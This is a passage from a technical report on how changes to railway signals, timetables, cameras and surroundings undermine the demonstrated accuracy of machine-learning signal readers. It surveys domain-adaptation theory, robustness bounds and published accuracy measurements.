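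A new timetable can cause a label shift even if no equipment changes. Network Rail described the December 2025 timetable as the biggest change on the East Coast Main Line in more than a decade, and ORR describes significant increases in traffic along the whole route. Trains that run closer together will probably meet more yellow and red signals. The industry could check this without camera footage, using an RSSB tool that estimates how often trains approach each signal at red. ORR describes the tool's use in assessing the risk of trains overrunning signals, but its estimates could also help an applicant work out how often a reader will have to recognise a red.

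A signal may also start to operate differently while its lamps stay the same. *Lightning strikes twice at Spital*, RSSB's account of a train that took a junction too fast, mentions that a signal's operation changed in 2013. Network Rail and the train operators had not effectively controlled the risk of speeding there, either when the signal changed or after an earlier incident in April 2022. The driver had expected to go straight ahead. People also rely on what a signal has usually meant for them, and they can make mistakes on an unfamiliar route.

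### Planned changes and changes that nobody decided

Vegetation can grow in front of a signal without anyone recording it, whereas a new signal head has to be ordered, which creates a date and a document that the train operator could in principle learn about. ORR lists obscured signals among the effects of lineside vegetation, and it found in 2024–25 that Network Rail's information on vegetation was of poor quality. The company has since improved its records. Until a record exists for a stretch of line, the only warning may come from a driver or the camera.

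Some deliberate changes may never appear in a list of signalling changes, because the person who decides on them isn't thinking about signals. A contractor may leave a ladder or a water tanker on a platform in front of a signal. New overhead wires or an advertising hoarding can clutter the view.

| Change | Main kind of shift | Pace | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New housing, LED lamp or relocated signal | Covariate | Sudden | Infrastructure manager |
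| Construction work near a signal | Covariate | Sudden | Contractor or neighbour of the railway |
| Vegetation | Covariate | Gradual | Nobody |
| Ageing camera | Covariate | Gradual | Nobody |
| New camera or windscreen | Covariate | Sudden | Train operator or maintainer |
| New line, speed or running hours | Covariate, often with label | Sudden | Train operator |
| Busier timetable | Label | Sudden or gradual | Operators and infrastructure manager |
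| New meaning for a light pattern | Concept | Sudden | Rule-making authority |

A new housing changes a signal's appearance overnight, but if crews install the design one signal at a time, it spreads across the network over years. An operator who tracks only a fleet's average error rate would see it rise slowly, even if the model had failed at each new housing from the day it was installed.

### Whether concept drift matters for signals

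The safe.trAIn project had to decide which of these problems applied to its obstacle detector for driverless regional trains. It uses "drift" for shifts that develop in service. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) say in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that data drift, a change in the distribution of operational data, requires a runtime monitor that can detect it in real time. Methods for detecting it exist, but the project had not applied them to its train. They dismiss concept drift as irrelevant because they assume that obstacles will not change significantly: "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train".

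The conclusion is sound for people on the track, because a picture that shows a person today will still show a person in 30 years. But the argument is about what obstacles look like, and a change in appearance is a covariate shift under the definitions above. Even if human bodies stay the same, people may wear new kinds of clothes and ride electric scooters. Under safe.trAIn's scheme, these changes count as data drift, so the project still needs the monitor that it hadn't applied.

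The assumption fails for signals because people design them. Unipart's signals went from imitations of the filament type to a one-piece moulded post in little more than a decade, and a new train may well run for three times that long. People also decide what signals mean, and in France a new ministerial order could change the response to an indication from one day to the next. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend adding to their list of concerns when a particular use requires it, and concept drift should go back on the list for signal reading.

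A new meaning may not require retraining, however. In the arrangement that EPSF analyses, a conventional program applies the rules, so engineers could edit that program without affecting the classifier's accuracy at recognising the lights. A model that went straight from the image to a braking command would need retraining.

Keeping the rules separate doesn't help if the infrastructure manager changes which track a signal serves. On a line with several tracks, the reader must pick out the light that applies to its own train. If two signals on a gantry swapped tracks, the correct answer would come from the other light, but the image could look exactly as before, so a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images could miss the change.

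## Why a change voids the demonstrated accuracy

A signal reader's error rate in service is an average over every kind of signal that trains meet. Suppose a share w₁ of all encounters is with signals of kind 1, which the model misreads at a rate e₁, a share w₂ is with signals of kind 2, and so on. The overall error rate is then

R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

where the shares add up to 1. A test set drawn at random from service estimates this sum as a whole. The testers don't have to know the individual terms or even list the kinds, because each kind turns up in the sample about as often as it does on the railway.

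A new signal housing adds a term to the sum that gives the model's overall error rate. Its share of encounters was zero when the testers collected their images, so the model's error rate on it had no effect on the result. A model that reads every new housing correctly would have scored the same as an otherwise identical model that misreads them all. The test therefore provides no evidence about the new error rate, however many images it contained.

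The limit does cover signals that existed at the time but that the testers happened to miss. A type of signal that makes up 0.01% of encounters has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 29,956 readings needed for a limit of 0.01%, so the testers would probably have caught a model that always misread it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model misreads one old housing in 10,000 and 5% of new ones. If a share s of encounters is with new housings, the overall error rate is

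R = (1 − s) × 0.0001 + s × 0.05

When new housings make up 1% of encounters (s = 1%), R is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the old rate, and the new housings account for more than 80% of the errors. If the safety case relies on a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, R exceeds it once new housings make up 0.2% of encounters.

If trains encounter all signals equally often, 0.2% corresponds to 80 signals on a network with 40,000, like Britain's. At three to five renewals a day, crews would install that many in two to four weeks if every renewal used the new housing.

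The average also doesn't show where the errors occur. If the infrastructure manager has replaced every signal on a branch line, s is 100% there and the reader misreads one signal in 20. On a train that passes 30 signals an hour, it would misread three every two hours on average, even if the national error rate was still close to its old value.

In practice, nobody knows the 5% in advance. All that is certain is that the new error rate can't exceed 100%, which gives

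R ≤ (1 − s) × 0.0001 + s

or roughly the old error rate plus the share of new housings. At a share of 1%, this limit is 1.01%, about 17 times the true rate in the example. To keep the limit below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the share would have to stay below 0.01%, which is four signals out of 40,000. With the new error rate unknown, only the share limits the loss.

The European design targets are even stricter. The target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allows only 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ errors per signal. Replacing a single signal out of 40,000 could add up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the error rate, about 7,500 times that limit.

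### General bounds on the loss

The limit on the new error rate, which is the old error rate plus the share of encounters with new signals, is a special case of a general result. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A misreading by the model is an event, so as long as the correct readings stay the same, the error rate can't change by more than this distance. If a share s of encounters is with signals that look like none of the old ones, and the rest of the mix is unchanged, the distance is exactly s.

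*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound of this type with an extra term for any difference in the correct answers. It defines the distance as twice the usual one, so at a share of 1% the bound comes to 2.01%. According to the paper, the bound is of little practical use because nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and because the distance takes in every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with the model's errors.

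A new windscreen illustrates the second problem. If its slight tint changes every image, the old and new images may have no exact values in common. The distance is then close to 1 and the bound is over 100%, even though the tint may not affect the readings.

Their main theorem replaces total variation with a distance suited to the model. It covers classifiers with two outputs, such as "path clear" and "anything else", and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in a class H, for instance all networks with a given architecture:

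R_new ≤ R_old + ½d + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

R_old and R_new are the model's error rates before and after the change. For any two models in the class H, the rate at which they disagree may differ between old and new images. The distance d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. It is unaffected by changes that leave every pair's disagreement rate the same, and developers can estimate it from unlabelled images.

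The square-root term accounts for the sampling error in that estimate. m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. λ is the combined error, on old and new images, of the best single model in the class. If λ is large, no model in the class is accurate on both.

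None of these terms is small enough for a safety case. A network that can read signals can presumably tell the new housing from the old, in which case ½d equals the full share s and the bound is no better than total variation. The square-root term is too large even when nothing has changed. For V = 1,000, which is very small for a neural network, reducing that term to 10⁻⁴ takes about 10¹⁴ images from each distribution, or more than 100,000 years of video at 25 frames a second.

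The last term, λ, may well be small, since human drivers read both housings, but a safety case would have to show that it is below about 10⁻⁴. That requires labelled images of the new housing, and anyone who has enough of them can test the model directly, without the bound. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reports that the classic bounds share this structure, combining the old error, a distance and a term that usually can't be quantified without labelled data from the new conditions.

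### Why no method can do without assumptions

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a cleverer algorithm can't, in general, get round this. The proof covers any method that learns from labelled examples of the old conditions and unlabelled examples of the new ones. Such a method may rely on three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some model in the class does well on both, and the correct answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two is missing, the remaining two don't guarantee success.

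After a change, a model that chooses between two answers can be no more accurate than a coin toss. Redko and colleagues give a form of this result in which, for some distributions, every method fails on some set of correct answers, however many examples it learns from. On that set, the method has a probability of at least one half of getting at least half of the new cases wrong.

In one of the survey's examples, the old data are evenly spaced points on a line, all with the answer 0, and the new data are points in the gaps between them, all with the answer 1. No point belongs to both sets, so no point changes its answer and the covariate shift assumption holds. The two sets are also hard to tell apart using any model that divides the line at a threshold. But a model trained on the old points has been trained only on zeros, so it will be wrong about every new point.

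EPSF's new housing is also a covariate shift, but according to these theorems, that alone doesn't ensure that the model stays accurate. Retraining on the old images with more weight on those that resemble the new conditions isn't safe either. The impossibility paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but where this reweighting makes the model much better at one and much worse at the other.

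More data doesn't necessarily help either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings most of the examples can be unlabelled. That would suit a railway, since trains can film new signals long before anyone labels the pictures.

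These worst-case results rule out a general proof, based only on old labelled images and new unlabelled ones, that a model will read signals in a new housing correctly. The model may still do so, since signal housings aren't designed to defeat neural networks. To show that it will, an applicant needs either labelled images of the new housing or an argument specific to how this model recognises signals.

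### Lost accuracy and lapsed evidence

Under R2, EPSF's note warns that accuracy could fall in service as the data ages. This is a prediction about the model's behaviour, and it may be wrong for a particular housing. The note separately requires the training database to remain valid. That condition concerns the evidence for the model's accuracy, and it applies as soon as trains meet signals that the test didn't represent.

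A change can lower a model's accuracy without voiding the demonstration of that accuracy, or the reverse. For example, a busier timetable can raise the overall error rate while the separate limits for each signal indication still hold, and the applicant can then recalculate the total. Conversely, the model may read a new signal housing perfectly, but no test has shown that it does. Similarly, a medicine past its expiry date may work as well as ever, but the manufacturer's tests no longer cover it.

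*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in statistical guarantees generally. The usual methods choose a model's settings once, on held-out data, and the user keeps them indefinitely. The guarantee assumes that the data distribution never changes, so a shift undermines it even if the error rate has not risen.

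A safety authority has good reason to act once the evidence of accuracy has lapsed, without waiting for proof that accuracy has fallen. R1 places the burden of proof on the applicant, and EPSF requires the safety demonstration to guarantee that the system is never used outside its scope of use. An operator doesn't meet either requirement by saying that nobody has shown the reader to be worse.

The evidence for the model's accuracy lapses on the day the new housing enters service, and the infrastructure manager can know that date. A fall in accuracy, however, becomes visible only through misreadings, some of which could send a train past a stop signal. A short run without misreadings is weak evidence that the model is still accurate, because a model that misreads 5% of new housings has a 36% chance of getting through its first 20 encounters without a mistake.

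This policy will sometimes restrict a reader that works well. It also requires someone to judge which changes count, because the mathematics of the weighted average doesn't determine whether a repainted post or a cleaner lens creates a new kind of signal. EPSF's wording is that the database entries "no longer match" the model's input. If this meant an exact match, every authorisation would be void at once, since no two images of a signal are identical.

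### Whether good models make the problem go away

Defenders of trained models can argue that a model's accuracy always depends on generalising, because every image in service is new to it. They can add that a network trained on many housings should learn to look at the lamps, the only feature that predicts the answer on all of them. Designers of a new housing also have good reason to keep the lights familiar, because they want drivers to recognise it immediately. Large pretrained models strengthen the case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) agrees that such models have significantly advanced object detection and scene understanding.

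Much of this is plausible, and the model's accuracy may hardly change for many new housings, but that doesn't mean the old evidence still applies. The test justifies confidence about unseen images because they come from the same population as the test images, and images of a housing that didn't exist when the test was run are outside that population. Zheng and colleagues argue similarly that strong benchmark results don't establish that a whole system will behave correctly, stay within its operating limits or fail safely when conditions shift.

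An applicant could try to demonstrate that the model generalises to new housing designs. Developers would keep whole designs out of training and check that the model reads each of them accurately enough. The sample size is then the number of held-out designs. If the model passes on all of ten held-out designs, the zero-error formula gives an upper limit of 26%, at 95% confidence, on the share of designs it would fail on. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 designs with no failures, which is probably more designs than any one railway has. The calculation also treats future designs as random draws from the same source as past ones, although a manufacturer may introduce a new design because it is different.

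Zheng and colleagues recommend recording such dependencies in a contract for each component, which states the conditions the component assumes and the properties its output should have when those conditions hold. For a signal reader, one condition would be that the signal's housing is on the list of tested housings. If a train encounters a housing that isn't listed, the reader may still be right, but the contract no longer guarantees it. Zheng and colleagues also want a component to report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat its output as reliable.

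### Guarantees that survive a limited change

Some guarantees remain valid as long as the change is small enough. A distributionally robust bound gives the highest error rate the model could have under any distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. Such guarantees differ mainly in how they measure distance.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their bound needs the model's old error rate e but no knowledge of its internal structure, so it works for large networks. If a share s of encounters is with signals unlike any of the old ones, their formula simplifies to

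R_new ≤ e + 2√[s(1 − s)e(1 − e)] + s(1 − 2e)

With e = 10⁻⁴ and a share of 1%, this limit is 1.21%. It is higher than the 1.01% from the simple calculation because it also covers other changes of the same size, such as one that makes trains meet the hardest old signals more often. The table below compares the limits for this example.

| Basis of the limit | Error limit at a 1% share | Share at which the limit reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Signals out of 40,000 |
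|---|---|---|---|
| New error rate known to be 5% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 80 |
| New error rate unknown | 1.01% | 0.01% | 4 |
| Ben-David and colleagues, first bound | 2.01% | 0.005% | 2 |
| Weber and colleagues | 1.21% | 0.0017% | Fewer than 1 |

How far such a bound overstates the error depends on the change. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for an image dataset and a text dataset, and the actual errors stayed clearly below the bound. In another experiment, they coloured low handwritten digits green and high ones red, then swapped the colours for the test. The model had learned the colours instead of the shapes and failed on the swapped digits. When they mixed the original and swapped digits in varying proportions, the bound was quite close to the actual error. A signal-reading model that recognised a carré by its board would have a similar problem if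 the housing changed.

Another approach measures the change in the images by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift needed to turn the old images into the new ones. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error measure grows by at most ρL, where ρ is an upper limit on this distance and L is the most that the error measure can change per unit of distance. The result assumes covariate shift, a known ρ and a provable L. Because a count of misreadings jumps from 0 to 1, L has to refer to a smoother measure that is never lower than the count.

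The bound is weak for signals because the housing takes up more of the picture than the lamps do. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a new housing changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each. The old and new images are then √(1,000 × 0.5²) ≈ 16 units apart. If a carré and a green signal differ by the full range in only 100 pixels, they are 10 units apart. The error measure has to rise from about 0 to 1 over those 10 units, so L is at least about 0.1. With 1% new housings, ρ is about 0.16 and the bound adds at least about 1.6%. Assuming that the model misreads every new housing would be better, because that adds only 1%.

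*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a way that fits a railway better. It allows every case to change by a small amount ε, and a share ρ of cases to change in any way. An ageing camera would come under ε, and signals with new housings under ρ.

The method applies to conformal prediction, in which the model outputs a set of possible readings. Developers use labelled images to set a threshold so that the set contains the correct reading with, say, 99.99% probability. After a shift, the guaranteed probability falls by ρ plus an amount that depends on ε. Developers can compensate by raising the threshold, which makes the sets larger. But once ρ reaches the permitted miss rate, here 0.01% or four signals out of 40,000, the set has to include every reading, so the train would have to allow for a carré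 at every signal and couldn't keep to a timetable.

Two papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* proves that a total variation shift of at most ρ weakens its guarantee by ρ. *When Environments Shift* allows for small changes combined with arbitrary changes to a share of the data, and applies this to safe planning in altered surroundings. These methods are useful when a user can tolerate an error rate of a few per cent, because another one per cent may then be acceptable. In signal reading, the initial error rate is so low that the allowance for change far exceeds it.

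### Showing that a real change is within the limit

Even a tight bound applies only if the change is no larger than the distance the bound assumes, and someone has to show that. Gokavarapu and colleagues let the designer either prescribe this distance or estimate it from samples at a stated confidence.

The size of a shift is hard to estimate for images. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data remains largely an open problem, and Ben-David and colleagues rule out accurate estimates of total variation for arbitrary distributions. Collecting more old images doesn't solve this problem. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) separates its safety margin into a part for the limited sample and a part for the shift. More data from the old conditions reduces the first part, but the second is the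 size of shift that the user has assumed.

By prescribing the distance, the applicant would promise that no future signal will differ from the tested ones by more than a certain amount. But the infrastructure manager, not the applicant, designs the signals. Its engineers specify a housing by its dimensions, materials and light output. They have no reason to calculate how far it would move an image in a network's input space, which also depends on the camera, the weather and the background.

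The share of changed signals is much easier to establish. With complete renewal records and a timetable, an analyst can count how many encounters will involve new housings without examining any images. However, the count misses unrecorded changes and doesn't show whether the other signals still look the same.

A small direct test gives a tighter limit than any of these bounds. If the model reads 299 independently chosen signals with the new housing and makes no mistakes, its error rate on them is at most 1% at 95% confidence. If the limit of 10⁻⁴ for the old housings still holds and 1% of signals have the new housing, the limit on the overall error rate drops from 1.01% to just under 0.02%, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

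## Measured losses of accuracy after the environment changes

Theory can't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose when its surroundings change, so researchers measure the loss, usually by training a model on images from one setting and testing it on images from another. No published study appears to have tested a signal reader on the same indications before and after the signals got a new housing or gantry, which is the change in EPSF's example. The closest railway experiments test a detector in other places, in other weather or on other datasets, and the closest test of redesigned equipment used road signs.

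### What the signal datasets could show

*FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna et al., 2020) presents the first public dataset of railway signal images. Two cameras in the driver's cab of a single train filmed six types of signal panel, producing about 105,000 images. The train has run twice a month since September 2017 between Villeneuve-Saint-Georges and Montereau, near Paris. The team, which included engineers from SNCF and Alstom, labels the panels "Chassis A", "Chassis C" and so on. These labels are much better evidence than a model-railway data sheet that EPSF uses *châssis* to mean the board holding the lights, not the structure that carries the board.

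FRSign would allow a partial test of how a model handles a new signal housing. Panels A, C and H can all show a single red, yellow or green light, but A has three lights in a vertical line, whereas H has six in a line and three more that complete an S shape. A developer could train a model on panels A and C and test it on the same indications on H. The recordings are also dated, and the full collection, of which FRSign is about a tenth, may include signals that SNCF Réseau replaced during the filming period. If so, a developer could compare the model's accuracy before and after the replacement. The paper includes neither test.

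One route has a limited number of signals, however often it is filmed. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) therefore uses a smaller but more varied French dataset, with 1,395 images from 25 lines, and avoids runs of consecutive frames. The dataset's developers included different light conditions but call its coverage "far from exhaustive". A companion paper, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), explains that they needed French images because most national networks have their own mix of signals, so a dataset has to be built for each one.

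GERALD, a separate public dataset from Germany, contains 5,000 signal images. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection, which the infrastructure manager DB InfraGO offers on request. Its 88 minutes of recordings from Hamburg and Berlin contain almost 600,000 labels on signals and about 35,000 on signal bridges, or overhead gantries. Researchers could use those labels to study gantries, but to measure the effect of a change they would also need to film the same place again after the infrastructure manager had rebuilt it.

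### Detectors in unfamiliar places

In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on railway images before and after training them on such images. The benchmark has 2,500 images for this task, with 1,500 for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for the final test. The team split them by location, so no place appears in more than one group.

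The scores are average precision (AP), which most studies of detectors use. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and here a box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half the total area the two cover. With a stricter threshold for reporting objects, a detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more objects. AP combines the results at every threshold into one number from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for two detectors, both first trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

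| Object | YOLO11L, COCO only | YOLO11L, with railway training | DINO-DETR, COCO only | DINO-DETR, with railway training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 9.1 | 26.7 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Catenary pole | 0.0 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Train | 35.8 | 43.9 | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Person | 45.4 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Bicycle | 6.9 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 |

The zeros for poles are unsurprising, because COCO has no category for them. It does have one for road traffic lights, which may be why the detectors found some railway signals. The results for people are more informative. A person beside a track looks much like a person in a street, yet training on railway images raised DINO-DETR's score from 54.5 to 71.2. Bätz and colleagues think this is probably because visual conditions in general photographs differ from those in railway scenes.

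These figures measure the accuracy gained from railway training. To measure the accuracy lost at a new location, the team would also have had to test the trained detectors on unseen images from the locations in their training data.

*Multi-task learning for panoptic perception in railroad environments* compares how a small detector for use on board trains performed on held-out images from its training dataset and on film from the front of Tunisian trains. Its developers trained it on RailSem19, a dataset of 8,500 railway and tram images from 38 countries. The detector found 53.4% of signals in the held-out RailSem19 images and 50.5% in the Tunisian film. The share it found fell from 49.4% to 43.4% for other trackside signs and from 82.7% to 75.3% for vehicles.

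The measured loss for signals was three percentage points, but the detector already missed almost half of them, so it had less accuracy to lose than a good detector. The developers labelled only "some images" from Tunisia by hand and don't give the number. If they labelled 200 signals, chance could move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the three-point difference might be due to chance. The share of vehicles missed rose from 17.3% to 24.7%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

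The largest gap between accuracy on a model's own dataset and accuracy elsewhere comes from R2DATO, a European research project building a shared "data factory" for driverless trains. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) made two railway versions of a detector trained on COCO. They trained one on OSDaR23, which has 45 scenes from Hamburg, and the other on RailGoerl24, which has 61 scenes from a test centre in Görlitz. On held-out scenes from the same datasets, the detectors' average scores improved by 181% and 180%, respectively. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the labelled one by at least 75%.

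In 2026 the team added a test on newly recorded German data. By the same measure, the Hamburg version now scored 3% lower than the original COCO detector and the Görlitz version 9% higher, so almost all of the earlier improvement had disappeared. At finding people, the Hamburg version scored 28.1, against 34.5 for the original detector, averaged over several overlap requirements.

The Hamburg version did find some trains in the new data (a score of 2.7), whereas the COCO detector found none. Most of these trains were far away and in the dark, and looked very different from those in the training scenes. According to the paper's own table, the training gave the detector a weak ability to detect trains but made it miss more people. This is a more modest result than Neumaier and colleagues claim. They present the train detections as proof that railway training is essential, and in their summary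 they report a substantial improvement across key object classes.

The Görlitz data also show that a training set of thousands of images can be narrow. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) report in *RailGoerl24* that they filmed all 12,205 frames at one site on 24 April 2024, none of them at night. They deliberately varied the people, who included children, pregnant women and someone in a kangaroo costume. This variety may be why the Görlitz version held up better at finding people, although neither report tests this.

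### Weather, darkness and new sensors

In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) trained obstacle detectors entirely on artificial images. They made these by pasting people, rocks, animals and vehicles into 10,000 empty railway scenes taken from videos filmed in five countries. They then tested the detectors on real film from an 80-metre site in Chengdu, China, equipped with machines that produce rain and smog.

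| Conditions | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet | Faster R-CNN | RE-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Rain | 52.4 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Fog | 38.9 | 36.1 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| Dark | 31.8 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 34.1 |

All four detectors lost between 45% and 51% of their score in the dark. Guo and Rambach call the results in fog and darkness unacceptable for safety-critical uses, although in their abstract they describe performance as consistent across environmental conditions. They suspect that the background images included too few foggy and dark scenes. This is plausible because the images were labelled only as sunny, rainy or snowy, but fog and darkness also make obstacles harder to detect, even for a detector trained on many such scenes. Training a second set of detectors on foggy and dark images would have shown how much of the loss better data could recover.

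The type of track made little difference. YOLOv5-s scored 57.3 on concrete slab track and 59.4 on track laid in stone ballast. Combining frames helped. When the detectors took a majority vote over 150 frames from a 15-second clip, they classified 92.7% to 97.2% of clips correctly. But these figures are broken down by type of track, not by weather, so they don't show whether voting restores a detector's accuracy in fog.

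*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, reports that detectors trained on artificial images often do significantly worse on real ones, because the objects, backgrounds and camera characteristics differ. An operator who prepares for a new signal housing by rendering images of it before it is installed should expect a similar loss. The Chengdu scores include this loss even in good weather.

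Changing the sensor can also affect accuracy. Ghasemlou, Soilán and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sensor Robustness and Spatial Generalization for 3D Railway Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, trained three models to label the parts of a railway in laser scans. The team then scanned the same new section of line with three devices. The models' results varied substantially between devices, which the team attributes to differences in point density, noise and scanning geometry. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on signals with different cameras, although FRSign's two cameras, which differ in resolution and pixel size, would make it possible.

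Another study of laser scans, *Few-Shot Segmentation of 3D Point Clouds Under Real-World Distributional Shifts*, comes closest to EPSF's concern because it treats changes to the infrastructure separately from sensor noise and moves to another region. It finds that few-shot learning, in which a model adapts from a few labelled examples, works better than ordinary retraining. However, the study is about monitoring railway structures and doesn't test how well models read lights.

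### Road signs with a new design

The best measurement of how a redesign can affect accuracy comes from Austria, where a designer had proposed clearer pictograms for road signs. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) tested whether models trained on the existing signs could read the new ones.

The researchers took 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways and replaced the pictogram in each with others from 24 classes, such as "no overtaking" and "cyclist crossing". They did this with the current Austrian, proposed Austrian and German designs. They then degraded the images with blur, noise, rain and lower resolution in exactly the same way for each design, so that corresponding images differed only in the pictogram. In total they made 756,000 images and trained 108 models. The table gives the accuracy of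 their main type of network, averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian signs | Tested on proposed Austrian signs | Tested on German signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian signs | 98.89% | 80.18% | 83.94% |
| Proposed Austrian signs | Not tested | 98.68% | 75.33% |
| German signs | 82.03% | 77.35% | 98.85% |

The error rate of a model trained on current signs rose from 1.1% to 19.8% when it was tested on the proposed design. Models trained on the new signs scored 98.68%, so the loss came from unfamiliarity and not from the signs being harder to read. The Chengdu experiment lacked this control.

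Most of the errors were in a few classes. Models trained on current Austrian signs correctly classified only 28.93% of the proposed "cyclist crossing" signs, and their accuracy on the worst class was 11.87%. But they still recognised 98.80% of the redesigned signs that set a weight limit for trucks. An operator who tested only a few classes could easily have missed the errors.

Accuracy on familiar signs predicted accuracy on new ones poorly. Models trained and tested only on the least degraded pictures scored 99.58% on the current design and 68.21% on the proposed one. Models trained on all levels of degradation scored slightly lower on the current design (98.89%) but much higher on the proposed one (80.18%), even though their test pictures were more degraded on average. Varied training images evidently reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

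Human judgement of how similar the signs look was also a poor guide to how well the models transferred. To a person, the proposed Austrian signs look more like the German ones than the current Austrian signs do, but the models transferred better between the German and current Austrian designs. Maletzky and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that a network only has to tell a fixed set of signs apart and may do so by small details that mean nothing to a driver. For instance, the current Austrian motorcycle has a rider and the proposed one doesn't. They found it hardly possible to predict which details a model would rely on.

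The study's pictures are artificial, and all the test pictures come from two photographs, one for each shape of sign. This allows a fair comparison of designs, because each design appears in the same two scenes, but the results are weak evidence of accuracy on a real road. The redesign also changed the part of the sign that carries the meaning, whereas a new railway signal housing leaves the lamps unchanged. On a railway, the loss of accuracy would therefore depend on how far the model relies on the board. The Austrian result makes it hard to dismiss that risk just because the new board looks much the same to a driver.

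### When accuracy held up

Track detectors lost little or no accuracy when trained on a different dataset. Bätz and colleagues trained three networks to find rails, using either RailSem19 or their own benchmark, and tested all of them on the benchmark's images. On a scale from 0 to 100, two of the networks scored slightly higher when trained on RailSem19 (38.3 against 37.6, and 37.5 against 37.0), and the third scored slightly lower (43.2 against 45.6). Part of the reason may be the amount of data, since RailSem19 has more than five times as many images as the benchmark's training set. Rails, unlike signals, also look much the same in every country.

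In the same study, accuracy over the whole image hid a much larger loss between the rails. The team trained networks to mark vegetation, again on either dataset. Over the whole image, one of them, DeepLabV3+, did almost as well when trained on RailSem19 as when trained on the benchmark. The area it marked overlapped the true area of vegetation by 84.7%, compared with 90.0% for the benchmark version. Between the rails, where plants can matter for safety, the overlap was only 16.7%, compared with 60.3%. The people who labelled RailSem19 had generally assigned plants on the track to the track itself, so the network had learned to do the same. The test covered just 65 images, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. It arose because the two datasets defined the correct answer differently, not because the railway had changed.

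General training can also transfer to a new environment when the task is detecting people. In the R2DATO test, the COCO detector found people in the new railway recordings better than the version trained in Hamburg, and almost as well as the one trained in Görlitz. COCO has 2.5 million labelled objects and presumably shows people in a much wider range of clothes, poses and lighting than 38 training scenes from one city.

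Larger pretrained models haven't yet shown the same for signals. Bätz and colleagues also tested YOLO-World, which searches for objects a user describes in words and had no railway training. It scored 43.5 for people but 7.0 for signals. *CogRail* (2026) tested models that combine vision and language on a harder task, judging whether an object near the track is stationary, moving dangerously or moving harmlessly. On a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, Qwen2-VL scored 43.9 without railway training and 73.3 after training on railway examples. Some other models got worse in certain tests after the same kind of training. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better, but a railway would need to test them on its own signals before relying on that.

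Training on a large, general dataset does not guarantee accuracy on other datasets either. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of photographs and tested them on others, counting only the types of object that both collections label. Scores still dropped sharply. On a scale from 0 to 1, a detector trained on Objects365, a very broad collection, scored 0.046 on COCO. The detector trained on Cityscapes, which contains only street scenes, transferred best, with an average of 0.287. Transfer between two collections also depended strongly on which one was used for training. The paper points to differences in how objects were labelled, how large they appear, and the scenes themselves.

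Accuracy thus held up best for objects that look alike everywhere, as long as the training images were varied and the labels had the same meaning in both settings. The developer of a signal reader can control the variety of the images and the meaning of the labels, but not how the signals look.

### Driverless cars in a construction closure

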